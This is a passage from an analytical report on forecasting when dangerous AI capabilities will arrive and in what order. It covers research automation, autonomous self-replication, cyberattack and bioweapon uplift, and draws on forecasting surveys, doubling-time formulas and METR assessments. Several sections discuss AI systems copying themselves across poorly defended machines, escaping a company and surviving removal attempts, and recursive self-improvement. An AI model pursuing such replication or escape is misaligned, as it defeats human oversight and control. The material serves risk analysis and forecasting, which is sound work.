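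Erdil's 2024 prediction is compatible with both sides because it concerned the abstract *parts* of research. AI could automate those parts early and still take a long time to automate the whole job.

#### How much would automated research speed things up?

Epoch AI's last argument is that researchers can't make progress without experiments, which need computing power. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) asked five researchers at leading AI companies to imagine replacing each employee with 30 digital copies that thought 30 times as fast, which would multiply the company's research effort by 900. Forethought concluded from the interviews that computing power would probably limit the benefit.

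Economists describe how easily one input can replace another with a number called the elasticity of substitution. Epoch AI cites an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. As an illustration, suppose the same number applies to research effort and computing power, with both starting at 1 and equally important. Then

speed of research = (0.5 × effort^−0.43 + 0.5 × computing^−0.43)^−2.33.

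If computing power stays the same, 900 times the effort makes research only about 4.5 times faster, and unlimited effort only about 5 times faster. At an elasticity of 1, the same 900-fold increase would make it 30 times faster. Epoch AI knows of no good estimate of the elasticity for AI research, so the true speedup from 900 times the effort could be near 4.5 times, near 30 times, or outside that range.

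A small speed-up would weaken the claim that research automation quickly leads to everything else. But it would not show that ordinary automation comes first, because research automation could still arrive first and have only a modest effect.

#### Which side has the better case?

Epoch AI is probably right that AI will automate many ordinary jobs before it fully automates research in every field, since laboratory sciences need so many physical skills. It is much less clear that AI will automate those jobs before it fully automates AI research specifically. AI has not yet fully automated AI research or automated most ordinary work.

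AI research currently appears to be ahead in partial automation. AI writes most of the code at leading AI companies, while its measured effect on job postings is small. But this compares the companies that build the technology, and adopt it first, with the whole economy. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* also found that AI-related freelance projects had larger budgets and more hours, so using AI at work doesn't always mean needing fewer people.

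A fairer comparison would use the same measure for AI research and ordinary office jobs, such as the share of tasks that AI can complete without help. Epoch AI has proposed a detailed list of an AI researcher's tasks for tracking this, because the existing occupational database describes the job too broadly. With similar lists for office jobs, both sides of the debate could make falsifiable predictions.

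### Does replication or research automation have to come first?

Strict component arguments fail in both directions for autonomous replication and research automation, even though people can make a plausible case that each requires the other.

None of the four abilities that replication needs, from obtaining the weights to keeping access, requires a new discovery about AI, since the copy only has to be as good as the original. Computer worms have copied themselves between machines since the 1980s without general intelligence. A system might need research ability to survive a determined search, because defenders could soon remove its copies unless it improved itself faster than they could respond. It would not need that ability to run on machines that nobody checks.

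To automate AI research, a system must choose experiments, write and run the code, and interpret the results. The company supplies the weights, computers and electricity, and its engineers can start as many copies as they can afford, so the system doesn't have to steal anything or hide from anyone. Full automation might also require AI to manage the computers it runs on. That would include installing models on new machines, as replication does, but not evading human control.

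The two capabilities share important requirements, including programming, fixing faults without help and completing long computer tasks. Progress on these skills brings both closer but doesn't show which comes first.

Companies spend heavily on automating research and have good reason to prevent self-replication, which is a reason to expect research automation first. The overlap in skills weakens this argument, because an agent that learns to manage servers for researchers also learns much of what it needs to copy itself. Self-replication could therefore emerge as a by-product of spending on research automation, and could come first if it requires a lower level of the skills the two share.

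Automated research would produce better agents, which would probably be better at replicating. Replication would do less to speed up research, because a system running on hacked computers would usually have far less computing power than a leading AI company. But this difference mainly affects how much time passes between the two capabilities appearing, rather than which appears first.

The order also depends on whether people are working against a capability. Defenders can improve computer security in response to replicating AI, which would make a threshold based on ordinary defences harder to meet over time. Research problems may also get harder as researchers solve the easy ones, but nobody is deliberately making them harder. This gives research automation some advantage over replication at the more demanding thresholds.

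The soundest prediction is that a model with published weights should be able to replicate across poorly defended machines before AI can fully automate AI research, because such replication requires no stolen weights and less of nearly every skill that both capabilities need. Palisade Research's chain of self-copying models is already close to this. None of the five arguments justifies confidence in either order for a leading company's closely guarded model, which would have to escape and then survive active attempts to remove it.

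## How well have forecasters predicted the order of AI capabilities?

Forecasters have usually ordered AI capabilities correctly when they expected them to appear many years apart, but have done no better than chance when they expected them close together. The evidence comes from surveys in which people forecast several capabilities at once, long enough ago to compare their forecasts with what happened. Only one of these surveys covered several dangerous capabilities, and its forecasts extended just one year ahead.

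### OpenAI's risk levels in 2025

From 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, the website AI Digest collected forecasts of AI progress during 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that 421 people responded. They were not typical of the public or of AI researchers. According to Epoch AI, half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

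Four questions used the risk levels in OpenAI's original 2023 Preparedness Framework. Before adding safeguards, OpenAI rated its models Low, Medium, High or Critical in four categories. One category, model autonomy, covered both self-improvement and avoiding shutdown, so it overlapped with AI research automation and autonomous replication. Respondents estimated the chance that each rating would rise by the end of 2025.

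| Category | Rise in question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model autonomy | Low to Medium | 65% | Rose |
| Cybersecurity | Low to Medium | 60% | Rose |
| Persuasion | Medium to High | 40% | No result |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Medium to High | 30% | Rose |

OpenAI gave its o3-mini model a Medium rating for autonomy at the end of January 2025, and its Deep Research tool a Medium rating for cybersecurity in February. In April it replaced the framework behind these ratings with one that tracks biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, but not persuasion. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

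The change also made the weapons question hard to settle. In May, Binksmith and colleagues expected to declare the question ambiguous, but the final results count it as a rise because GPT-5.2 seemed to meet the old definition of High.

A model could meet that definition either by helping an expert develop a new kind of threat or by helping someone with basic training create any such threat. Epoch AI found that many respondents had argued, probably correctly, that the first would be hard. They had not expected models to help non-experts enough to meet the definition in the second way.

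#### Were these good forecasts?

A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the result, where 1 means the event happened and 0 means it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25. For the three rises with a result, the median forecasts score

(0.35² + 0.40² + 0.70²) / 3 = 0.26,

which is slightly worse than answering 50% each time.

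The order these forecasts implied was more accurate. If each rating had a constant chance of rising at any moment, independent of the others, the forecasts implied a 75% chance that autonomy would rise before weapons, a 72% chance that cybersecurity would rise before weapons, and a 53% chance that autonomy would rise before cybersecurity. The ratings did rise in the order of autonomy, cybersecurity, and weapons, since OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, released in April, still fell short of High for biological and chemical weapons.

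This is weak evidence of skill, because a random order of three events is right one time in six. The questions also started from different levels, since weapons and persuasion were already at Medium when the survey opened, while autonomy and cybersecurity were still below it. A forecaster could therefore believe that help with weapons was the most advanced of the four capabilities and still give it the lowest chance of rising, because its next step was harder.

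Only two pairs of questions compared the same level. For autonomy and cybersecurity at Medium, the forecasts were five percentage points apart and the ratings rose within about a month of each other. For persuasion and weapons at High, OpenAI dropped persuasion before anyone could score it.

The one-year window also makes the order hard to tell. Respondents estimated whether each rise would happen in 2025, but not when during the year, and all three happened. Without the dates of OpenAI's ratings, three correct "yes" answers would fit any of the six possible orders.

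### Benchmark forecasts for the same year

The respondents also predicted the best scores that AI would reach on five benchmarks by the end of 2025. Epoch AI gives these results:

| Benchmark | Score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems; 1 is an expert's reference solution) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 55%, or 72% after o3 | 88% | 80.9% |
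| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, or 24% after o3 | 40% | 40.7% |

These forecasts were good on the whole, although the near-perfect one for FrontierMath involved some luck, because errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open. Among people who answered before the announcement, the median forecast for the end of 2025 was below the score o3 had already reached. People who answered afterwards were about 10% too high.

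The forecasts were furthest off on Cybench. Some respondents thought companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores. The organisers had also told respondents that the best score so far was 35%, unaware that the US AI Safety Institute had measured 45%.

The four percentage scores give a rough forecast of order, because respondents presumably expected models to master the benchmarks with higher predicted scores sooner. They predicted the highest score for SWE-bench, followed by Cybench, OSWorld and FrontierMath. Cybench narrowly overtook SWE-bench in the results, so the forecast ordered five of the six pairs correctly. But the benchmarks were already in the predicted order when the survey began, so copying the starting order would have done equally well.

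The survey also gives some evidence on whether forecasts for different capabilities err in the same direction, which would help keep the predicted order right even when the dates are wrong. Binksmith and colleagues found that answers to most questions correlated positively, so people who expected fast progress on one measure tended to expect it on the others. The median forecasts, however, were too low for Cybench (by 20 points) and OSWorld (by 13) but too high for SWE-bench (by 7).

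Forecasts about the wider world were worse. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Respondents also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share. Some respondents gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. For the benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained the answer, compared with only 58% for revenue.

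AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes another survey by the same organisers. The survey closed on 25 January and covers benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up work. Its forecasts run to the end of 2026, so full results can't appear before 2027.

### A conditional forecast about biological weapons

Forecasters can get a date badly wrong and still make a useful conditional judgement. The best example comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, which surveyed 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments.

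The Institute asked experts for the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, whether by accident or on purpose. The median answer was 0.3%. The Institute then described 13 capabilities that AI might gain and asked how each would change the answer. The median rose to 1.5% when experts were asked to assume that AI matched a top team of virologists at working out what had gone wrong in laboratory experiments.

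Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but when the Institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio ran the test, they found that OpenAI's o3 had reached it by April 2025. AI had probably also gained a second capability, giving strong answers to long questions about creating biological threats.

The AI Security Institute had already seen a model beat experts at a similar task but had not yet published the result. The experts who made the forecasts were therefore wrong about current AI capabilities as much as future ones.

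#### Was the conditional judgement more reliable?

The conditional judgement has an advantage over the date because it tells people what to believe once the capability arrives, whenever that is. Someone who accepted both of the median expert's figures should now put the annual risk nearer 1.5% than 0.3%. The two figures also imply a limit on how likely the capability was. The question supposed that AI would reach it in early 2026, and by the consistency rule for cross-impact matrices, that could have had a probability of at most 0.3 / 1.5, or 20%. (Medians from a group need not fit together exactly, so this is only a rough check.)

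Nobody can yet say whether 1.5% is accurate, though, because this conditional judgement is almost impossible to check directly, unlike the date, which was easy to check and wrong. Even if no such epidemic occurred, it would take about 250 years for the evidence to favour an annual risk of 0.3% over 1.5% by 20 to 1.

There is also a reason to think it was too high. Experts who didn't expect AI to pass the virology test until the 2030s would have taken a pass in early 2026 as a sign of surprisingly fast progress in everything else that matters for making a weapon. If the test was easier for AI than they thought, passing it is weaker evidence of that broader progress. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues supports this explanation, since mid-2025 models gave novices no significant help with practical work.

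The experts' other conditional estimates are harder to dismiss because they concern a practical ability. The median expert estimated that the annual risk would be 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies made their safeguards hard to bypass and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. These figures suggest which safeguards to prepare, even if nobody knows when the capability will arrive.

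Experts' predicted dates were years too late for programming as well as virology. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that AI would score 33% on a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed, about five years early.

### Rankings from surveys of AI researchers

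The longest forecasts of order come from surveys of people who publish at leading AI conferences. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed 352 researchers in 2016. Each respondent estimated when a few of 32 milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a bestseller, would become feasible. "Feasible" meant that one of the best-funded laboratories could reach the milestone within a year if it chose to.

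Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, checked which of the 32 milestones AI had publicly met by February 2023. The table compares its verdicts with the median forecasts of respondents who named the year by which they thought each milestone had a 50% chance of being met.

| Forecast in 2016 | Met by February 2023 | Not met by then |
|---|---|---|
| Under 6 years | Win at poker; group unfamiliar images; sort very long lists; answer simple factual questions | Beat people at Angry Birds; beat the best StarCraft players; learn Atari games in 20 minutes; fold laundry |
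| 6 to 9 years | None | Telephone banking; translate as well as an amateur; write a good school essay; recognise an object after one example; master Go from as few games as a person plays |
| 10 years | Make a video from a new angle; transcribe speech; write simple Python code; answer open-ended questions; answer questions with no settled answer; explain its moves in games | Learn to translate speech from subtitles; read aloud like an actor; pick up a random computer game; beat professionals at all Atari games; outrun people over 5 km; assemble LEGO; write a top-40 song; imitate a particular singer's songs; work out the physics of a virtual world |
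| 20 years or more | None | Decipher a newly found language; write a bestseller; match the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition; do publishable mathematics research |

#### Counting the pairs

Ten milestones had happened and 22 had not, which gives 220 pairs with a known order. The researchers gave both milestones the same median in 58 of these pairs. By this report's count, they ordered 105 of the other 162 pairs correctly, or 65%. That is better than the 50% expected from guessing but lower than the 79% and 85% for the 1964 panels.

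Most of the success came from pairs that the researchers expected far apart:

- When the medians were at least five years apart, they had 78 of 96 pairs right (81%).
- When the medians were closer than that, they had 27 of 66 right (41%).

The four milestones in the last row account for 40 of the correct pairs. Without them, the researchers ordered 65 of 122 pairs correctly, or 53%. They could tell that mathematics research was harder than answering factual questions, but they could hardly rank the milestones they expected within about ten years.

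Of the 57 mistakes, 33 came from expecting a game-playing or robotics milestone too early. Some of these milestones may have been feasible even though no one had achieved them. AI companies moved much of their effort from games to language models after 2016, and Rethink Priorities counted only what the companies had shown in public.

The verdicts involve judgement. The author changed two of them, on StarCraft and on explaining moves, after readers commented. Another reader soon argued that Microsoft's Bing chatbot could write a good school essay, and the author agreed. Counting the essay as met changes the share of correct pairs only slightly, to 67%.

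Rethink Priorities also tested the order by shuffling the forecast dates at random among the milestones, which worsened the researchers' Brier score from 0.21 to 0.31. Making every date 1.5 times later worsened the score to 0.26, and making every date 1.5 times sooner worsened it to 0.29. The ranking therefore contained useful information, although this was only one random shuffle, and the few very hard milestones probably explain much of the result.

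#### How the ranking changed

Later surveys asked about most of the same milestones. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that respondents in 2019 expected many of them sooner than the 2016 group had. The next rounds partly reversed this shift. The 2025 journal version of Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues' *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which covers those rounds, reports later expected dates than the 2016 survey for 15 of 18 tasks. But between 2022 and 2023, the year ChatGPT became widely known, the expected dates for 21 of 32 tasks moved earlier.

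The order changed as well. For 31 tasks that appear in both the 2016 and 2023 rankings, the rank correlation is about 0.64 by this report's calculation. Folding laundry fell from 3rd to 21st, while writing a school essay rose from 16th to 2nd. These changes made sense after several years of rapid progress in language and slow progress in robotics, but someone planning from the 2016 ranking would have expected AI to fold laundry before it could write a school essay.

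The 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), had 2,778 respondents and seven new tasks. Respondents expected the last of the 39 tasks, solving a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, to take 27 years. They expected a robot to be able to wire a new house in 17 years. As Aaronson reported, AI proved the Unique Games Conjecture in October 2026 and the Riemann hypothesis in November, three years after the survey. No robot is known to have wired a house, so the task respondents placed last has arrived before one they expected ten years earlier.

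The researchers had made the same mistake about mathematics in 2016, when they expected AI to need more than 30 years to match the best Putnam competitors. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam exam, where the best human score was 90.

Two of the new tasks are closer to the dangerous capabilities. Respondents ranked improving an existing language model by further training 18th. They ranked finding and fixing a security flaw in widely used software 33rd, after folding laundry and assembling LEGO. AI can now do both software tasks, but the definition of "feasible" is too loose to establish which became feasible first. None of the 39 tasks covers persuasion, autonomous replication or help with biological weapons.

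#### The effect of question wording

Half of the respondents named the year by which an event would have a given probability of happening, and the other half gave the probability that it would happen by a given year. The two questions should produce the same forecast, but in 2023 the first group gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task within 17 years, while the second group gave them the same chance within 34 years.

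The wording of a question can reverse the predicted order of milestones that are close together, because its effect varies between milestones. Rethink Priorities looked at ten milestones from the 2016 survey and found that asking for probabilities produced later forecasts for five, the same forecasts for three and earlier ones for two.

In 2023, one group of forecasters gave machines a 50% chance of doing every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, while another group gave them a 50% chance of doing every *job* better and more cheaply by 2116. Jobs consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job, and the second date should not be 69 years later. Grace and colleagues suggest that thinking about particular jobs first, or about employers' willingness to adopt AI, may have affected the answers.

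Different groups can also agree on an order while disagreeing about dates. Grace and colleagues report that in 2016, researchers who had studied in Asia expected machines to outperform people at every task within 30 years, compared with 74 years for those who had studied in North America. Both groups, and those who had studied in Europe, expected AI to automate truck driving and shop work first, then surgery, and AI research last. Their agreement doesn't show that the order is correct, and nobody can check it until AI has automated most of these jobs.

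### Were the orders more accurate than the dates?

Forecasters predicted dates most accurately one year ahead, when they could extrapolate from recent benchmark scores. In recent longer-range forecasts, the predicted dates have mostly been too late, by about five years for the virology and programming tests and by more than twenty years for famous mathematical problems.

By contrast, the researchers surveyed in 2016 predicted the overall pace nearly correctly. Rethink Priorities estimated that they had expected about nine milestones by February 2023, and ten had happened. But they were often wrong about which milestones would be reached. Progress was faster than they expected in text and programming and slower in games and robotics, so the errors cancelled out in the total but made the predicted order wrong.

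The errors in these surveys differed between fields, whereas a forecast order can survive when every date is wrong in the same direction. This matters for comparing cyberattack with persuasion or help with biological weapons. A forecast that puts two such capabilities only a year or two apart falls in the range where the researchers surveyed in 2016 did no better than chance. Shared errors may still preserve the order of similar capabilities, such as those that depend on long computer tasks, but these surveys contain too few dated examples to test that.

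## Can the gaps between capabilities be forecast?

A forecaster can calculate the time between two capabilities if both depend on the same kind of task and AI keeps improving at a steady pace. But estimates of that pace have changed several times since 2024, and the calculated gaps have changed with them. Gaps are harder to forecast than order because a change of pace that affects every capability equally changes the length of every gap but not the order. Automating AI research makes gaps even harder to forecast, since it could speed up everything that comes after it.

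### Two thresholds on one scale

The simplest model measures both thresholds in task length, which is how long AI's longest tasks would take a human expert. If task length doubles at regular intervals, then

gap = doubling time × log₂(longer threshold / shorter threshold).

The logarithm is the number of doublings between the two thresholds. If one capability requires 4-hour tasks and another requires 64-hour tasks, the ratio is 16, which is four doublings.

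AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives two estimates of the doubling time for cyber tasks, 8 months as of November 2025 and 4.7 months as of February 2026. The gap, which is four doublings, is 32 months at the first rate and about 19 months at the second. The estimated gap shrank by more than a year in three months, but the order stayed the same. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted, and AISI could not tell whether they marked a new trend or a one-off jump.

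Estimates of the doubling time for software tasks have drifted in the same way. The measurements come from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) calculated how the doubling time had changed by August 2025. AISI later made its own calculation from METR's results.

| Tasks and period | Doubling time | Gap for a ratio of 16 |
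|---|---|---|
| Software, long-run average | 210 days | 28 months |
| Software, 2024 | 185 days | 24 months |
| Software, January to August 2025 | 135 days | 18 months |
| Software, since late 2024 (AISI's calculation) | 4.2 months | 17 months |
| Cyber, estimated in November 2025 | 8 months | 32 months |
| Cyber, estimated in February 2026 | 4.7 months | 19 months |

The formula does not include the task length of today's best model, which nobody knows precisely. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that by the end of the year the best model would handle tasks of about 24 hours at a 50% success rate. By March this looked much too low, as Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, compared with about 5 for a model released two and a half months earlier. But the 95% interval ran from 5.3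 to 66 hours, a range of 3.6 doublings, or about 15 months at 4.2 months per doubling. An error in the starting point shifts the forecast date of every later threshold by the same amount, so it does not affect the gap between any two of them.

Errors in placing the thresholds do affect the forecast gap. If a forecaster knows only that the ratio between the thresholds is between 4 and 64, the gap at 4.7 months per doubling could be from 9 to 28 months. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, faced this problem when forecasting an "Automated Coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Daniel Kokotajlo had thought this would require a task length of three years at 80% reliability. He lowered that to one year because Opus 4.6 had impressed him, which brings the milestone forward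 by about six months at his preferred doubling time of 4 months. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, were unsure whether any finite task length corresponds to an Automated Coder.

Existing tests are also too short to measure demanding thresholds. The longest task in AISI's set takes 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. The newest models complete nearly all of those six. A 64-hour threshold is well outside the range in which AISI has measured the doubling time. AISI warns that its results don't show when AI will reach any particular threshold or how well it would do against defended systems.

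### When one capability improves faster than another

The formula assumes that both capabilities improve at the same rate. If they don't, which one appears first can depend on how demanding the thresholds are.

Suppose AI can complete 2-hour tasks in domain A, and this length doubles every 8 months. In domain B it can complete only half-hour tasks, but the length doubles every 4 months. If the risk-relevant capability in each domain requires completing 64-hour tasks, the one in domain A needs five doublings and arrives after 40 months. The one in domain B needs seven doublings but arrives after 28 months, which is 12 months earlier even though AI starts out behind in that domain.

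| Threshold in both domains | A arrives after | B arrives after |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 8 months | 12 months |
| 8 hours | 16 months | 16 months |
| 64 hours | 40 months | 28 months |

A forecaster who ranked the two domains by current ability would predict the wrong order for thresholds above 8 hours, though the right one for thresholds below that. Slowing progress in both domains by the same factor would not change the order. If both doubling times were twice as long, A would take 80 months and B would take 56. Similarly, halving both yearly rates in the earlier cross-impact example left the odds of each order unchanged.

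In practice, closely related skills appear to improve at similar rates. AISI's February estimate of the doubling time for cyber tasks differs from its calculation for software tasks by only half a month, which adds up to two months over four doublings.

Capabilities improve at more varied rates when developers train for some tasks and neglect others. Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures of ability around the time reasoning models appeared. It found acceleration in three but no sign of it in the fourth, which comes from a test that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent training may not have focused on such restricted conditions.

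Much of that training is reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the scores. It works best when a computer can check the answer. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), therefore matters for AI research automation because it added tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

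If AI's judgement improves more slowly than its coding, judgement will determine when AI fully automates research, and forecasts that use a doubling time based on coding tasks will put that date too early. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), 15 of the 25 researchers interviewed drew a similar distinction between having research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected having ideas to be harder for AI.

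Persuasion and help with biological weapons don't fit the task-length scale. A conversation that changes someone's mind may require great skill but take only ten minutes, and a novice in a laboratory struggles with physical work whose difficulty task length doesn't measure. At best, the formula applies to cyberattack, autonomous replication and AI research automation, so it covers only three of the ten pairs of capabilities.

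### Does faster pretraining mean shorter gaps?

In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5, which seemed to offer a more general measure of pace. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text, and pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which released the data, proposed pretraining loss as a shared measure for safety standards.

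*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, examines how well 13 models predict a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

The data do not justify dividing every gap by seven, which would reduce 19 months to less than three. Loss does not include the effects of reinforcement learning, which has produced much of the recent progress. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general index of capability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss also changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. During roughly the same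 period, AISI saw models go from failing most apprentice-level cyber tasks to completing one at expert level, progress that was barely visible in the loss.

Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two indices of general capability have stayed on trend, without the same break. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

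The break may also be a one-off. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of accumulated research at once. That would produce a steep fall without any lasting change of pace. Mowshowitz also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI used only a small amount of text.

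Forecasters could not calculate the gaps between dangerous capabilities even with a perfect measure of loss, because nobody knows what loss a model needs for any of them. Yudkowsky remarked when the data came out that no one had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. Forecasters can reasonably infer from the acceleration that gaps calculated in 2025 are too long, but not by how much.

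### Why AI research automation is a special case

A model that becomes better at AI research might speed up AI development, which would shorten every gap that follows. If automated research doubled the pace, for example, a gap of 19 months would shrink to 9.5 months. Improvements in hacking or persuasion don't greatly change the pace.

The effect could also compound, because better AI would be better at the research that improves AI. Suppose the first doubling of task length takes 4.7 months and each later doubling takes 20% less time than the last. Four doublings then take 14 months instead of 19. If this continued forever, infinitely many doublings would fit into 23.5 months, so AI would pass every finite threshold by then. In reality, something would have to stop the process, but people disagree about how soon.

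Progress could speed up before AI fully automates research, which METR (2026) thought an Anthropic risk report had overlooked. The gap before research automation could therefore shrink, as well as the gaps after it. In the interviews by Field and colleagues, 18 of the 25 researchers said automated research would amplify other AI risks, with one saying that it "just speeds up other threat models".

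#### Slow and fast positions

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for RAND, describes three positions on what happens once AI matches people at key intellectual tasks.

The researcher Paul Christiano expects a gradual transition in which AI speeds up research slightly, then modestly, then dramatically, and the world sees the effects of each stage before the next. He expects the move from human-level AI to systems far beyond it to take years. This is still very fast by ordinary standards, since his "slow" path only requires world output to double over four years before it first doubles in one year.

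The mathematician I. J. Good suggested in the 1960s that self-improving machines could cause an "intelligence explosion", and Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later developed the idea. People who expect this think automated research could compress years of progress into months or weeks. It could happen inside a company before outsiders notice.

Others expect persistent bottlenecks. Algorithms may become harder to improve, or progress may depend on hardware, data or theoretical insights that AI can't easily speed up. On this view, a decade or more could separate fully automated research from superintelligence. Field and colleagues cite the AI researcher François Chollet as one critic who expects such bottlenecks.

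In the interviews, opinion seemed to depend partly on where people worked. Researchers at leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often expected obstacles that would require new ideas. Computing power came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews and data in five. Both groups have reasons for bias. Companies need to impress investors and attract people who already believe in rapid progress, and academics told the interviewers that their profession rewards scepticism. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, so the proportions don't describe the field as a whole. Of those 25, only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself.

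Sarma and colleagues add that no forecast of this transition has reached its predicted date, so nobody has a track record of predicting it. They think the best evidence would be the share of AI research that AI does. Even that could mislead, since companies may need increasing automation just to maintain the current pace.

#### What the evidence from 2026 adds

The main new evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). As Mowshowitz (2026) summarises it in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the increase and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found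 most informative, and METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) takes the METR report as strong evidence that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than he had thought, but weaker evidence that progress will keep accelerating afterwards. He argues that a doubling of speed rules out the strictest bottleneck theories, but that a shortage of computing power could still become a serious limit later.

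The formula for research speed used earlier supports him. If computing power stays fixed and matters as much as research effort, even unlimited effort can multiply the speed by at most

2^(e / (1 − e)),

where e is the elasticity of substitution between the two. At an elasticity of 0.5, the maximum is exactly 2. A company that has already doubled its speed through extra research effort alone must therefore have an elasticity above 0.5. But at 0.7, the value used earlier, the maximum is about 5. Anthropic's reported doubling is compatible with that, so its progress could still level off soon after full automation.

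The doubling may have another cause. In a late-2026 addition to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the blogger points out that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. AI agents were not good enough then to explain that increase. Anthropic's similar increase in late 2025 could have come from the same change in training, made later. If so, it would be a one-time increase and would provide little evidence about how automated research will affect later gaps.

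A smaller experiment also gives some reason for caution. In July, METR (2026) tested AI agents on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People need about $2,500 of labour for each 1% improvement. METR estimated that even the better agents stopped being more cost-effective than people at a budget of about $3,000, which buys roughly a 1% improvement. The agents worked alone and ran on older models than those Anthropic was using in October, so the result doesn't contradict the assessment.

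AI is probably speeding up research at Anthropic, though Google reported no significant acceleration in its own assessment. The probable speed-up at Anthropic is a reason to expect somewhat shorter gaps than those calculated from 2025 trends. This evidence doesn't show whether the speed-up will compound once research no longer needs people, which matters most for the gaps after research automation.

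### AI 2027 and its revisions

The best-known forecast of these gaps is *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI goes from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027. Its authors have since published regular updates, which use the following milestones:

- **Automated Coder**, as described above.
- **Superhuman AI Researcher**, roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI.
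- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI**, which is better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks.

| Date | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Full coding automation to superintelligence during 2027 |
| February 2026 | The same steps from late 2027 to mid-2029, if progress continued at its measured pace |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
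| August 2026 | Dates slightly earlier; Kokotajlo gives a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher likely in 2027; a 35–65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 |

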